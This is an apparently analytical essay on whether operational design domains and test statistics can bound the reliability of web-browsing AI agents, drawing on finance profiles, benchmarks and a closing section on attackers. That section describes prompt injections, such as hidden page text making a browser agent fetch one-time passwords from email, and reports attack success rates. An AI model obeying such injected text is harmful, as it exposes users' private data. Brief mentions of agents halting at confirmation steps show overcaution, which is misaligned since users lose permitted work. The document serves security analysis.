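The most detailed proposal for software agents comes from finance. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, want each bank to issue a document for every agent it deploys, with a claim that tests could prove wrong. Hsu is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks, and the draft comes from a working group at MLCommons, a non-profit. The scope of the claim for a deployment D is

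> S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is the autonomy tier, which runs from T0, where the agent only reads or suggests, to T4, where it acts without anyone approving its actions at the time. O is the ODD. A⁺ and A⁻ are the classes of action that the agent may and may not take, and C is the control envelope, the safeguards around the agent. D is the deployment, a particular model version with its harness, tools, credentials and owner, so a bank can't simply reuse a vendor's claim about the product.

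One of the paper's examples is an agent that reviews alerts about suspicious transactions. Its domain covers two kinds of retail banking alerts: those for customers who split payments to avoid reporting rules, and those for money that moves through accounts unusually fast. The agent may read case data, draft a summary of what happened and recommend a decision, which an analyst must approve. It may not close a case, contact the customer or freeze an account. Sanctions evasion, terrorist financing and other jurisdictions are outside the domain.

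Hsu and colleagues list 52 candidate use cases like this one, from mortgage origination to insurance claims. Each varies with the customers, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences of failure and the jurisdiction. They can standardise the other three axes, but only the headings of the ODD, which each institution has to fill in.

The action axis is easier to reuse outside finance. It has twelve classes, ordered roughly by how hard the action is to undo. Here they are with hypothetical examples from travel booking:

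| Class | Travel example | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Look up fares | Not applicable |
| A2 Analyse | Compare total costs | Not applicable |
| A3 Draft | Write an itinerary for the traveller | Fully |
| A4 Recommend | Suggest a flight | Fully |
| A5 Write internally | Add a note to the company's travel system | Yes |
| A6 Submit internally | Close a travel request | Partly |
| A7 Communicate externally | Email a hotel | With difficulty |
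| A8 Transact within limits | Hold a fare | Partly |
| A9 Move funds | Pay for a ticket | No |
| A10 File with a regulator | Submit a visa application | No, and it has legal effect |
| A11 Change access | Let another person use the company card | No, and it increases other risks |
| A12 Delegate | Create a second agent to find hotels | It increases what the agent can do |

The entries in the first row are the least convincing for a web agent. They mark reading as "not applicable", with a note that this ignores data leaks and theft, which are outside the profile. Reading the live web is risky because a request for a page can carry private data in its address, and the page that comes back may contain text that a stranger wrote to redirect the agent. Handling those risks separately may be reasonable for a bank's own database.

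A profile also has an expiry date. Both worked examples last one month, and some changes end them sooner. A bank ordinarily has to reissue or retest a profile if it

- extends the agent to a new ODD,
- adds a more consequential class of action,
- gives the agent new access,
- removes a critical control,
- changes how several agents delegate to one another, or
- changes the model or harness in a way that could alter tested behaviour.

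The claim also stops holding whenever the agent operates outside any part of S(D).

The bank makes these changes itself or can learn about them from a supplier. An airline that redesigns its checkout page has no reason to tell the people who run someone else's agent. A web agent's profile would need an entry such as "a site changes in a way that affects the agent", but its developer could easily miss such a change.

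Hsu and colleagues also grade the evidence on each axis. Level 1 relies on the bank's own documents, Level 2 on its own tests, and Level 3 on tests by an independent assessor. The overall grade is the lowest of the four axis grades, so a web agent with independently tested controls but an untested description of its domain would be at Level 1.

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) defines an "operational envelope" ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩ of permitted actions, subject areas, safety properties, regulations and autonomy level. Its example is a bank's compliance analyst agent, which may report suspicious activity but not approve a loan, and must never tell a customer about a report. A run complies if every step satisfies every element, so an auditor can later find the step that broke a rule in the log. Companies outside banking could use a similar specification.

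### When the domain is open by construction

Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that their profile doesn't fit the platforms some financial companies now run, on which employees build their own agents. BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees do so, and Stripe's platform connects one agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools. The ODD of such a platform is "open by construction", because tools are chosen during each session and people constantly create new agents. A profile for the whole platform would be too broad to be a meaningful commitment.

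The paper proposes certifying a ceiling instead. The platform's operator claims that no session can exceed a stated level of autonomy without passing a stated gate, use an action outside a permitted set, or reach data it isn't authorised to see. Software has to enforce these limits, not just a written policy, and the platform has to keep a permanent record of the limits that applied to each session. One counterexample disproves the claim and invalidates the profile of every agent built on that platform, because those profiles rely on the platform's controls.

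A ceiling like this concerns containment only. As Hsu and colleagues put it, it "says nothing about whether any particular agent's work is good".

A general-purpose web agent is more like one of these platforms than like the alert reviewer, since nobody knows in advance which sites it will use or what it will find there. The comparison is imperfect because a platform needs a closed registry of approved tools, and a browser would be a single entry that lets the agent reach every shop, forum and bank with a website. If an agent has a browser, listing its tools therefore does little to limit its environment unless the operator also limits where the browser can go.

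### An example: booking business travel

Between the bank's alert reviewer and an agent for "any website" there are agents with a fixed purpose that still depend on other people's sites. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) describes the easier kind of travel agent, a support agent for airline reservations that can look up tickets and issue refunds but has no access to the internet. Suppose that a company instead wants an agent to book trips for its employees on the live web. Its ODD might look like this:

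| Line | Condition | How can the operator check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Five named booking and airline sites, and their payment pages | By software |
| Account and data access | One traveller's name, passport and loyalty numbers; no email and no other employees' records | By software |
| Actions | Search, hold and book; never change or cancel an existing booking | Only by judgement |
| Money | At most $2,000 per trip, on a card with that limit | By software |
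| Language and jurisdiction | Pages in English; contracts under US or EU law | Only by judgement |
| Page content | Prices, dates and refund terms are true, and no text is there to mislead the agent | Not checkable |
| Counterparties | Sellers that an experienced travel clerk would accept as genuine | Only by judgement |
| Duration | At most 30 minutes per booking, and no more than a month since the last test | By software |

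The definition also has to state how to treat anything its table leaves out. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two conventions from ASAM's OpenODD format. In restrictive mode, anything unspecified is outside the domain, and in permissive mode it is inside. Restrictive mode is the sensible choice for sites, data and actions, where software can block everything that isn't on a list. It works badly for page content, because almost every page contains something nobody specified and would be excluded.

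The four lines marked "by software" are easy to enforce. The harness can refuse any address that isn't on the list, the company can withhold records the agent doesn't need, the card issuer can decline a payment that is too large, and a timer can end the session.

The line on actions is harder for software to check if the agent works through a graphical interface, because the harness may see only a click at a certain position on the screen. Whether that click holds a fare or buys it depends on the button underneath, which the airline designed and may have labelled "Continue", so a person or a model has to interpret the page. If the airline offered a separate software command for each action, the harness could enforce this line by permitting "hold" and blocking "cancel".

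Language and jurisdiction are another mixed case. Software can usually recognise English, but the governing law has to be found in the terms and conditions, and an English-language site may sell through a subsidiary in another country. Sellers can also vary within an approved site. A marketplace might list a large hotel chain next to a flat whose owner joined yesterday. A travel clerk would judge the listings by their reviews, photographs and prices, and a language model could do much the same.

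*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* excludes neural networks as detectors of unfamiliar inputs because they would need their own training and safety evidence, and therefore another ODD. Similarly, if a model decides whether a seller looks genuine, its developer should be able to say for which kinds of sellers and listings the model's judgments are reliable.

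The line on page content is the only one the agent can't check before it buys. Everything it knows about a fare comes from a page. It can compare two sites, but both may repeat the same error from a common supplier. It can learn more after it acts. In *Agentic Problem Frames*, Park (2026) uses business travel as a case study and warns developers not to treat a successful booking request as proof of a booking. Park recommends that the agent look for a confirmation email or query the booking's status, and that a person approve the final itinerary. The agent in the table has no access to email, so it would have to query the status. That check would catch a failed booking, but only after the purchase, and it wouldn't reveal that the hotel's description was false.

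The table also lacks a row for how the pages work. Carmakers can limit a driving system to roads with visible lane markings. The developer of a web agent might similarly require checkout pages to resemble those it tested the agent on, but nobody has a unit for measuring that resemblance.

### Does this describe the environment or the agent's mandate?

A car engineer might object that half of the travel table is a job description. Its entries for sites, data access, actions and spending limits state what the agent's employer allows, whereas an ODD is supposed to describe the conditions around the system. Park calls his specification an "Agentic Job Description", and the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) calls its authorisation document an "operational mandate". The Forum's definition of an agent's operational context lists the workflow, users, systems, classes of data and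 jurisdictions, but these don't cover hazardous conditions comparable to ice on a road.

This objection applies most clearly to the enterprise envelope. It also applies to most of Khlaaf's categories and to the ODD axis in Hsu and colleagues' profile, which includes the consequences of failure. Those consequences are a good reason to test an agent more thoroughly, but they aren't a condition under which the agent works. The objection has less force against Bensalem and colleagues' proposal. Its governance and social dimensions do put part of the mandate inside W_ODD, such as who has authorised what and where policy forbids the agent to go. But W_ODD also covers physical conditions, sensing and context, and the list of permitted tools is in the separate autonomy envelope. The proposal is vaguer about the web, since it doesn't say which states of a website count.

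A case from Tuan and Sanyal suggests that the distinction matters in practice. In a trial at a Vietnamese bank, they ran an agent that screened new customers against a United Nations sanctions list, though its decisions had no effect. It missed two matches because a rule for converting names to the Latin alphabet dropped the diacritics from Vietnamese names. The agent was doing its assigned job in its assigned subject area, so a list of permitted actions or applicable regulations would not have shown that it was outside the conditions in which it worked. Showing this required a statement about its inputs, such as "names arrive with their diacritics intact".

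Park borrows a formula from software engineering that explains why such a statement is necessary:

> S, K ⊢ R

The result people want (R) follows from the specification of what the machine does (S) together with knowledge about the world it acts on (K). The mandate belongs to S. An agent specified to click the cheapest fare labeled "refundable" will get a refundable booking only if the site's label is accurate, and that assumption belongs to K. An ODD that omits K gives no grounds for expecting R, however precisely it lists permissions.

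Hsu and colleagues could reply that in a bank the use case already fixes most of the environment. The ODD for their alert reviewer specifies the case-management system, the transaction histories and the filing standard, all of which the bank controls or at least knows well. *Setting AI in context* supports this reply with its finding that a use case can be narrow enough for the ODD to cover the whole operational context. The reply is much weaker for an agent on the live web, because naming a site in the ODD doesn't determine what the site's owner will publish tomorrow. The World Economic Forum similarly distinguishes deployments within one organisation from those in open ecosystems, where there may be no single authority and companies need additional governance.

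Khlaaf could instead answer that her categories are meant to help people find hazards before deployment. A table of hazards doesn't need to contain values that a machine can monitor. This is fair, but a developer who fills in her taxonomy still has to write the operating conditions.

In principle, software can have an ODD that includes its environment. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) defines an ODD for any computing system as a set of pairs, each matching a level of service to a context in which the system can deliver it. In its example, a small networked device handles ten packets per second as long as interference, which engineers can measure in decibels, stays below a stated level. The travel agent's developer would like to write "books correctly 99% of the time on pages up to this level of difficulty", and lacks only a way to measure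 difficulty.

The objection therefore seems right about performance claims and mostly wrong about containment claims. A company that gives its agent a card with a $2,000 limit can promise that the agent won't spend more than that on the card, whatever web pages it visits. But to promise that the agent will book the right flight, the company has to say something about the pages the agent will visit.

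## How far can the conditions of the open internet be listed and tested in advance?

A developer who lists the kinds of pages an agent can handle also has to test the agent on enough of them. A developer can do this to a modest standard for five named travel sites, where about 300 test bookings without a failure would support a claim that the agent fails at most about once in a hundred bookings, as long as the sites and the model stay much the same. No developer can do it yet for the open internet. Nobody knows which features of a page make it hard for an agent, pages keep changing, small errors compound over a long task, and results go out of date before most developers can collect enough of them to show high reliability.

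### Which features of a page matter?

Suppose a developer describes pages by ten attributes, such as language, layout, pop-ups and payment method, and allows five values for each. That gives 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on live websites in *ClawBench* and paid an average of $7.51 per task for their most successful model. At that price, trying every combination once would cost about $73 million, and a single try gives little evidence of reliability.

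Even a short list of conditions can produce many combinations. In *AutoODD*, Martin, Patrikar and Scherer (2025) described the conditions for an aircraft's collision-avoidance system with five categories (time of day, cloud cover, background, season and weather), which gave 1,440 combinations. To test a subset of these, they had a language model choose one value from each category, turned the description into a test, and recorded whether the system failed. A statistical model estimated which other combinations were likely to cause failures, and it overrode the language model's choice at a fixed fraction of steps.

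A test of the method used an image classifier trained on coloured digits, with one digit, one colour, or ten random digit-colour pairs left out of the training data. The search worked much better when a whole digit or colour was missing than when random pairs were, because it could use the pattern in the gaps. It also relied on a human expert to supply the categories, and how to supply them for websites is still an unsolved problem.

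Software testers can also shorten the list by covering every pair of values instead of every full combination. Ten attributes with five values each would then need only a few dozen tests. These tests can expose a failure that two attributes cause together, such as one triggered by a pop-up on a page in German. But *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* points out that they can't give a valid failure rate for an AI system, because they ignore how often each situation occurs.

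One candidate for an attribute that predicts difficulty is the number of steps in the task. Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark run by the OSU NLP group at Ohio State University, grades its tasks by how many steps a person needed. An older agent, Agent-E, completed 49.4% of the easy tasks (up to five steps), 26.6% of the medium ones and 6.8% of the hard ones (eleven or more), according to Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*. Step count is clearly useful, but it describes the task rather than the page, and it isn't known until someone has completed the task.

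The type of site is a less useful condition to list. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 50% of academic tasks but 11% of software-development tasks, while GLM-5 scored highest of all the models on work tasks and completed no travel tasks. Some of these categories contain only a handful of tasks, so the figures are noisy. But if the difficult types of site vary this much from model to model, a developer would have to rewrite the site-type entry for each one.

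Visual design also matters, but how much depends on how the harness presents pages to the model. In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions that imitate different eras of web design, and kept the tasks and data the same. When the model Qwen-3 VL 8B worked from screenshots with the clickable elements marked, its success rate ranged from 2.6% to 21.4% across versions. When it read the pages' HTML instead, its success rate ranged only from 20.4% to 27.8%. An ODD entry such as "uncluttered layout" could therefore be essential for one agent and nearly irrelevant to another that uses the same model.

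Developers have good reason to list and test specific conditions instead of saying that the agent works on any page a person would find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) compared which kinds of simple questions about text and images people and models got wrong. Across 19 kinds of question, those that were easier for people tended to be harder for models (correlation −0.64). Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest for people and the hardest for models. The questions aren't web tasks, and the researchers picked ones that some model had failed, but an agent that works from screenshots has to read text in images all the time.

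Some conditions are easy to list. When Zhang and colleagues assembled their tasks, they left out sites with regional restrictions, mandatory phone verification or government ID checks. A developer could write these into an ODD today, because each has a yes-or-no answer. These conditions help determine whether an agent can finish a booking, but they are little use for predicting whether it will book the right flight.

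### How quickly do pages change?

A list of conditions would also need regular updates. The best available figure comes from *WebCanvas*, which moved recorded web tasks from an older collection, Mind2Web, onto live sites. Within a year, 12% of the tasks it sampled had expired, according to *WebForge* (2026).

This probably understates the problem for agents, because it counts only tasks that no longer work. If an airline redesigns its payment screen, the task hasn't expired, because a customer can still buy a ticket, but an agent may no longer be able to. Pages also vary at any one moment. Zhang and colleagues note that sites test different layouts on different visitors and vary them by region and account, so a developer and a customer could get different pages at the same address.

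Ishmam and Marino's six versions show how much such changes can matter to an agent that developers have trained on one design. They trained a small model, Qwen-3 4B, on the oldest version only:

| Version tested | Before training | After training on version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (oldest) | 22.0% | 23.0% |
| 2 | 18.4% | 19.1% |
| 3 | 19.4% | 16.5% |
| 4 | 20.7% | 15.2% |
| 5 (current style) | 18.8% | 9.7% |

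Training on one version raised the model's success rate by one percentage point on that version but lowered it by nine points on the most modern one. Training on the first five versions worked much better, raising success on the unseen sixth from 23.0% to 29.7%. Ishmam and Marino tested only small open models, so these success rates are weak evidence of how well the best agents available today would perform. Even so, the results suggest that an agent tuned closely to five travel sites as they look this month may do worse when those sites change.

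### Small errors over a long task

If each step of a task succeeds with probability q, and errors are independent, the agent completes s steps without an error with probability

> P(success) = q^s

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time. To complete the task 99% of the time, it needs to get each step right 99.99% of the time. Real tasks can be nearly this long. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a median of 64 browser commands when it succeeded. A 64-command task would succeed 53% of the time at 99% reliability per command, and 94% of the time at 99.9%.

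*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, warns of this effect and suggests testing each subtask separately. One early developer did this with an agent that fixed problems with cloud servers, testing its information gathering, calculations and reasoning one at a time. Shavit and colleagues accept that such tests don't show whether the agent can chain the subtasks together.

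The formula can underestimate or overestimate an agent's reliability. An agent that notices it has picked the wrong date can go back and correct the mistake, which makes it more reliable than the formula predicts. But if it misreads "refundable" at the start, it may complete every later step smoothly and still buy the wrong ticket.

Kelly and colleagues' results give some idea of how independent errors are. Their benchmark has 136 families of four closely related questions, and each model answered every question six times. From these answers they calculated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each. This measure is much stricter than single-try accuracy. A model that answers one question correctly in five of six tries has a single-try accuracy of 83%, but only a 33% chance of being right on four tries out of four.

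The five best of 18 models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. GPT-6.2 Astra fell least, from 97.8% to 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% to 63.0%, partly because it sometimes refused to answer.

If all sixteen answers were independent, Gemini 4 Carbon's single-try accuracy of 95.6% would imply a strict score of about 49%. Its actual strict score was 80.5%, mostly because a model tends to give the same result each time it sees the same question. Its failures across the four related questions were almost independent, since treating those questions as independent predicts a score of 77.4%, about three points below the actual score.

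An agent booking a trip mostly sees different screens, so its steps are probably more like the related questions than like repeated tries at one question. That makes the simple multiplication a reasonable first estimate. It also means that twenty successful runs on one checkout page are weak evidence that the agent will succeed on a slightly different one. The error rates shouldn't carry over to web agents, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models had previously gotten wrong, and gave the models no tools and no chance to correct a mistake.

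### How much can a clean test record prove?

Suppose an agent completes n test bookings with no failures. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. A developer can reject, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would make the record less than 5% likely. The limit is where

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. So 300 bookings without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1%. One failure among them would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

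The same rule produces a well-known estimate for self-driving cars. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles when Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, wrote *Driving to Safety* (2016). Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives their published figure of n = 275 million miles without a death. They calculated that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that many miles. Waymo's much larger fleet had covered nearly that distance by June 2026.

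Bookings are much easier to accumulate than miles because a developer can run many agents at once. But the rule assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the situations the agent will meet later, and that neither the agent nor those situations change.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* uses a simple example to show how an unrepresentative sample distorts measured accuracy. A classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, while one who uses 900 dogs and 100 cats measures 86%. With the actual ratio of dogs to cats in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7%, so both testers reported the wrong number despite working carefully. Similarly, a developer who tests mostly one-way fares will overestimate how well an agent performs for customers who mostly book complicated trips. Someone who builds a page to deceive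 the agent also breaks the assumption that the pages it meets are drawn at random from some distribution.

Change over time limits how much anyone can prove. Hsu and colleagues' example profiles for bank agents last one month. A company that makes ten bookings a day collects 300 results in that time, so it can't show a failure rate much below 1%, even if its agent never fails. To show a rate of no more than one in 10,000, it would need 30,000 results without a failure, or 1,000 a day. A large travel platform might manage that, but few employers could. If the platform wanted separate evidence for each of five sites, it would have only 6,000 results per site, enough to show a rate of no more than one in 2,000.

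The model can change as well. In the summer of 2026, Kelly and colleagues used the newly released Gemini 3.5 Flash to help select their questions. Before they ran the final evaluation, Google had retired that model and was sending its traffic to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A developer who had spent the summer testing an agent on the older model would have had test results for a system that no longer existed.

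### Copied sites and live sites

Because live web pages change, many researchers test agents on copies of websites. The best-known example is WebArena, a closed environment with 812 tasks. In the original tests, GPT-4 completed 14.41% of the tasks and people completed 78.24%. Scores on such benchmarks then rose quickly, and researchers began to ask how well those scores predicted performance on real sites.

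*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Human judges found success rates far below those that developers had reported on an earlier benchmark, WebVoyager. Many recent agents did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. WebVoyager also uses live sites, but only 15 of them, so the drop is better evidence of narrow benchmarks and generous scoring than of agents doing worse on live sites than on copies, though it is often cited for the latter. Later in 2025, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reported a best score of 42.3% on the same 300 tasks, by GPT-5 with the SeeAct harness.

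Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, from April 2026, is harder because its tasks, such as placing an order or submitting a job application, change something on a real website. A person first completes each task and identifies the web request that would finalize it. When an agent sends that request, a browser extension records its contents and blocks it, so the agent uses the real site without placing the order or submitting the application.

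| Benchmark | Sites | Tasks | Success rate | Lowest failure rate a perfect score could support (3/n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Copied | 812 | 14.4% (GPT-4) | 0.4% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 136 live | 300 | 42.3% (GPT-5) | 1% |
| ClawBench | 144 live | 153 | 33.3% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 2% |

The last column is generous because it assumes the tasks are a random sample of web use. *WebRetriever* (2026) criticises existing live benchmarks for covering too few sites, subjects and kinds of request.

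ClawBench tested eight models on 153 tasks. 68 of the tasks were not completed by any model, and GPT-5.4 completed only 6.5% of the full set. The same models score far higher on WebArena and similar benchmarks, but the tasks are different, so the gap can't be attributed solely to the difference between copied and live sites. Some failures came from things that copies usually lack, such as systems that block automated visitors. Others came from caution, as six of the eight models often reached the final confirmation step and stopped there. ClawBench counts this as a failure, but for a claim about safety, buying the wrong ticket is very different from buying none.

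All eight models date from early 2026 or before. Their successors are considerably stronger, so agents would probably score much higher now. Public results haven't kept up with these newer models. Princeton's *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard has stopped adding models while its team works on ways to measure reliability.

Live tests are also harder to grade. Zhang and colleagues' judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with human reviewers on 93% of one model's runs and 85% of another's. A judge that disagrees with people on 7% of runs can't confirm a failure rate of 1%. On their copied sites, Ishmam and Marino could check answers with fixed rules, and the results matched a model judge's 99.87% of the time. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) says it's unclear whether scores on the original WebVoyager stay the same from one run to the next.

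*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues that controlled and live tests complement but can't replace each other. That seems right for a web agent's developer. In a controlled test on a copy of a website, the developer can change one thing at a time, such as the layout, and see what breaks. A small sample of live runs then shows whether the copy left out something important.

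### Could a developer learn the domain from data?

If nobody can write the list, software might be able to derive it from records of where the agent has worked. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* does this for systems with numerical conditions, such as an aircraft's altitude and speed. Each recorded situation inside the domain becomes an anchor point. A new situation x gets a score αᵢ(x) between 0 and 1 for its closeness to each anchor, and the method combines the scores:

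> α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If x scores 0.6 for one anchor, 0.5 for another and zero for the rest, its total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The situation counts as inside the domain if the total reaches a set threshold. When a situation known to be outside the domain scores too high, the method shrinks the reach of the anchors that contribute most. The researchers tested the method on artificial data and on a case from aviation.

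To use this for web pages, a developer would have to represent each page as numbers, so that pages with similar numbers are about equally hard. Language models can already convert text into numbers that reflect its meaning, and Martin and colleagues use this technique for their test descriptions. But pages with similar meanings can differ in difficulty. If an airline changes one button from "Hold fare" to "Buy now", the page's numbers hardly change, even though the right action is different. Kelly and colleagues found the same problem with much simpler material. In one family of four nearly identical questions, 15 of 18 models failed the same one and seldom failed the other three. An anchor at any of those three would have put the fourth inside the domain.

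*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* treats the domain as a probability distribution. An engineer builds a tree of conditions, states how common each one is, and describes how they depend on each other, for example that warm days are more common in summer. Software then calculates the probabilities of the combinations and can use them to draw a representative set of tests and work out how many tests the engineer needs for a given level of confidence. The paper's worked example is an automatic train.

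This looks more promising for websites, at least for a fixed set of them. A company can use its logs to count how many bookings involved a login, a foreign currency or a change of fare. If these proportions shift, it can reweight its old test results instead of running every test again. But reweighting can't help with kinds of pages the company has never tested, and the agent will keep finding those on the open internet.

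### Does a capable agent need a list at all?

People use the web without an ODD. They cope with new layouts because they understand what a shop or a form is for, and capable models may do the same. Arunkumar and colleagues describe handling unseen tasks with very little special training as a defining feature of agents built on language models. On this view, developers should measure how often the agent succeeds instead of trying to list conditions.

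Good evidence supports part of this. People in Ishmam and Marino's study completed 97.1% of tasks on each of the six versions, so the design didn't affect their completion rate. The small model trained on none of the versions also performed more consistently across designs than the one trained on the oldest. The best models in Kelly and colleagues' study could solve at least one question in every family, and consistency is improving fast. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% on the study's strict measure, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 73.7%. People answered only 90.8% of the benchmark's original questions correctly, which is lower than the best models' single-try accuracy on the full set.

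The comparison with people is incomplete, however, because site owners design pages for human customers and lose sales if those customers get stuck. Banks and shops also have procedures for the mistakes people usually make. Models make different mistakes, which these pages and procedures may not catch. Greater ability also can't remove every condition, because a site that requires a code from the customer's phone will stop any agent that doesn't have the phone.

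Shavit and colleagues come close to arguing for measurement. They expected unforeseen events to slow the adoption of agents, just as such events had slowed self-driving cars, and saw few better options than testing the whole agent in conditions as close as possible to real use. But somebody has to choose those conditions. A developer who reports that an agent completed 99% of bookings still has to say whose bookings they were, on which sites, in which month and with which model. Those details also define a domain, by describing a sample instead of listing attributes, and this is probably the more practical approach for websites. However, a sample gives the agent no rule for deciding whether a page it hasn't seen before is inside the domain.

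## What changes when the environment contains attackers and reacts to the agent?

A sample of ordinary pages can't represent a page that someone wrote to make the agent fail. Anyone who can post a review or comment on the live web can try to write one, and can study the agent and try again if the first attempt fails. Defences have improved quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that none of 1,100 attempts against its newest browser agent succeeded with its strongest safeguards on. But in a separate test on coding tasks, using a stronger attacker raised the attack success rate against one of its models from 3% to 91%. Sites and people also react to agents without meaning any harm, and an agent can respond badly, as a volunteer programmer found in February 2026.

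### A condition that someone else controls

The ODD for the business-travel agent included the condition that no text on a page is meant to mislead the agent. The agent can't check this condition, and other people control whether it holds. A dishonest seller may post misleading text precisely because agents read the site, whereas rain falls regardless of whether a car is coming.

Attackers weaken the developer's claim that the agent behaves acceptably inside its domain, whether the domain includes hostile pages or excludes them. If it excludes them, every successful attack happens outside the domain, so no attack can count as evidence against the claim. Tesla's published limits had the same effect for crashes at junctions. If it includes them, the claim holds only if the agent behaves acceptably on the worst page anyone can write.

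The usual attack is prompt injection, in which someone puts text in content an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) lists documents, tool results, support tickets and web pages as places where such text can appear. The attack is possible because a language model receives its user's request and the contents of a page as one stream of text. The harness can label each part, but even a model trained to follow those labels sometimes fails to do so.

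Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages. When the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the instructions and may follow them. The attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, since they can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

Keeping the agent on reputable sites removes only part of this danger. A booking company writes its site's menus and payment pages, but hotels write the descriptions and guests write the reviews, and a rule that permits the site's address permits all of that text.

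The damage can also spread to other sites. Since 1995 browsers have enforced a same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's data. An agent that works in a user's browser may be able to read every site where the user is logged in. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) describes an attack that the security team at Brave, a browser company, demonstrated on Perplexity's Comet browser. The user asked only for a summary of a page, but hidden text on it made Comet fetch one-time passwords from the user's email. *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (Darinor, 2026) reports that University of Washington researchers tested seven browsers with built-in agents in early 2026 and found that in four of them, an injection on one page could make the agent read data from another site.

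### How often do attacks succeed?

The most detailed recent figures for browser agents come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1. Testers built 110 web environments, each containing an attack that the agent was certain to encounter. They developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, then used them against newer models, making ten attempts in each environment. A program checked whether each attack worked.

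Anthropic ran the test with and without its safeguards. One safeguard checks what a tool returns and flags anything resembling an injected instruction before the model acts on it. The other checks each action the model proposes and blocks it if it looks dangerous.

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Environments with at least one success, no safeguards | Successful attempts, with both safeguards |
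|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% |

These are good results, and Anthropic judged every successful attack to be of low severity. The tested product always runs the first safeguard, so no customer gets the version without any. Still, finding no successful attacks in 110 environments is compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.7% of similar ones, by the 3/n rule. This calculation counts environments because the ten attempts in each one aren't independent. Counting all 1,100 attempts would wrongly lower the limit to 0.3%.

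The newer test also used a fixed set of attacks that had worked on an older model. Measuring how well defences hold up against these attacks is useful, but the test is easier to pass than an earlier browser test by Anthropic, in which an adaptive attacker could combine known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment.

OpenAI's published figure is similar to Anthropic's results without safeguards. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that the model resisted 99.99% of direct injections but 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive in outside content, so about 2.9% of indirect injections succeeded. The two companies used different attacks, so the figures don't show which company's agents are safer.

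A benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan allows some comparison between companies. Its 1,804 attacks come from public contests in which people tried to hijack agents, and most of them worked against several models. The attacks cover 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and operating a computer through its graphical interface. Given 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from any other company. Against most other models, the attacker succeeded between 24% and 53% of the time. Fable 5.1 did worse in graphical interfaces, where attacks succeeded 4.1% of the time.

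Scores on the benchmark also depend on the set of attacks. When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder, a technology news site, reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts. Anthropic's September figure for the model was 4.8%, and its figure for Fable 5 rose from 2.8% to 6.5%. The later results include nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Anthropic had begun testing its models with a filter that sends some requests to an older model, but found that this didn't make them less robust on the benchmark.

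### Why an average is a poor bound

An agent's failure rate on ordinary pages is an average over the pages it is likely to meet. If P(w) is the probability of situation w, and f(w) is the chance that the agent fails in it, the average is the sum of P(w) × f(w) over all situations. An attacker can look for the situation where f(w) is highest, however small P(w) is.

In the browser test, all 29 successful attempts against Fable 5.1 without safeguards came from ten environments. The success rate in those ten was 29%, compared with an overall average of 2.64%. An attacker who found one of them could therefore expect a success rate eleven times the average.

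Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

> P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

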